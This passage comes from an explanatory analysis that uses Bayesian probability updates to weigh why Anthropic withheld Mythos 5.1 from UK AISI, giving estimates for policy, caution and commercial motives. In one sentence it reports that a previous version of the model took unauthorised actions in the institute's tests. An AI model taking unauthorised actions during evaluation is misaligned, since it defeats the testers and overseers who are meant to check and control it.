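The table also lists the causes as mutually exclusive, although motives can combine. OpenAI might have limited the launch because of the request and also welcomed the chance to add computing power. An analyst can add this combination as a fourth explanation. If all four explanations start out equally likely and the combination has likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.6, pressure alone ends up about 54 per cent likely and the combination about 40 per cent. Pressure would then be 94 per cent likely to have played a part, but much less likely to have been the only reason.

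The method cannot find an explanation that nobody listed, and an analyst can choose likelihoods that lead to the answer they prefer. Writing the likelihoods down at least lets a critic point to any that look wrong. It's also wise to choose them before working out the result.

### Mythos 5.1 and the missing evidence

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI is harder to explain. The company may have been following the White House's wish for American testing first, or it may have been cautious after the previous version took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. The reason may also have been commercial, if Anthropic wanted to keep the government's goodwill before its share sale or lacked the staff to support another tester.

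The best available evidence is the institute director's statement that no organisation outside the United States had the model. If American policy drove the decision, the probability of this would be high, perhaps 0.9. A company worried about safety would have less reason to exclude every foreign organisation, so the probability might be 0.3 if the motive was caution, and 0.2 if it was commercial. If the three explanations were equally likely before considering this evidence, the updated probabilities are about 64 per cent for American policy, 21 per cent for caution and 14 per cent for commercial reasons.

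The date when the White House first told Anthropic of its policy is missing, and it could change this result a great deal. If the policy caused the decision, Anthropic almost certainly knew of it before the launch on 1 September, so the probability of contact before the launch is about 0.9. If something else caused the decision, contact before the launch and contact after it might be equally likely, at 0.5 each.

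| What the date turned out to be | American policy | Company caution | Commercial reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still unknown | 64% | 21% | 14% |
| Before the launch | 76% | 14% | 9% |
| After the launch | 26% | 44% | 29% |

It would also help to know whether OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Sol and Luna from UK AISI, whether Anthropic offered the institute a test without internet access, and whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1 since the White House withdrew its request. Even with those answers, the motives may have combined, since Anthropic could have welcomed a policy that spared it another British test after the trouble with the previous version.

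A parliamentary committee could ask Anthropic when it first heard from the White House, and a US congressional committee could ask for the messages themselves.
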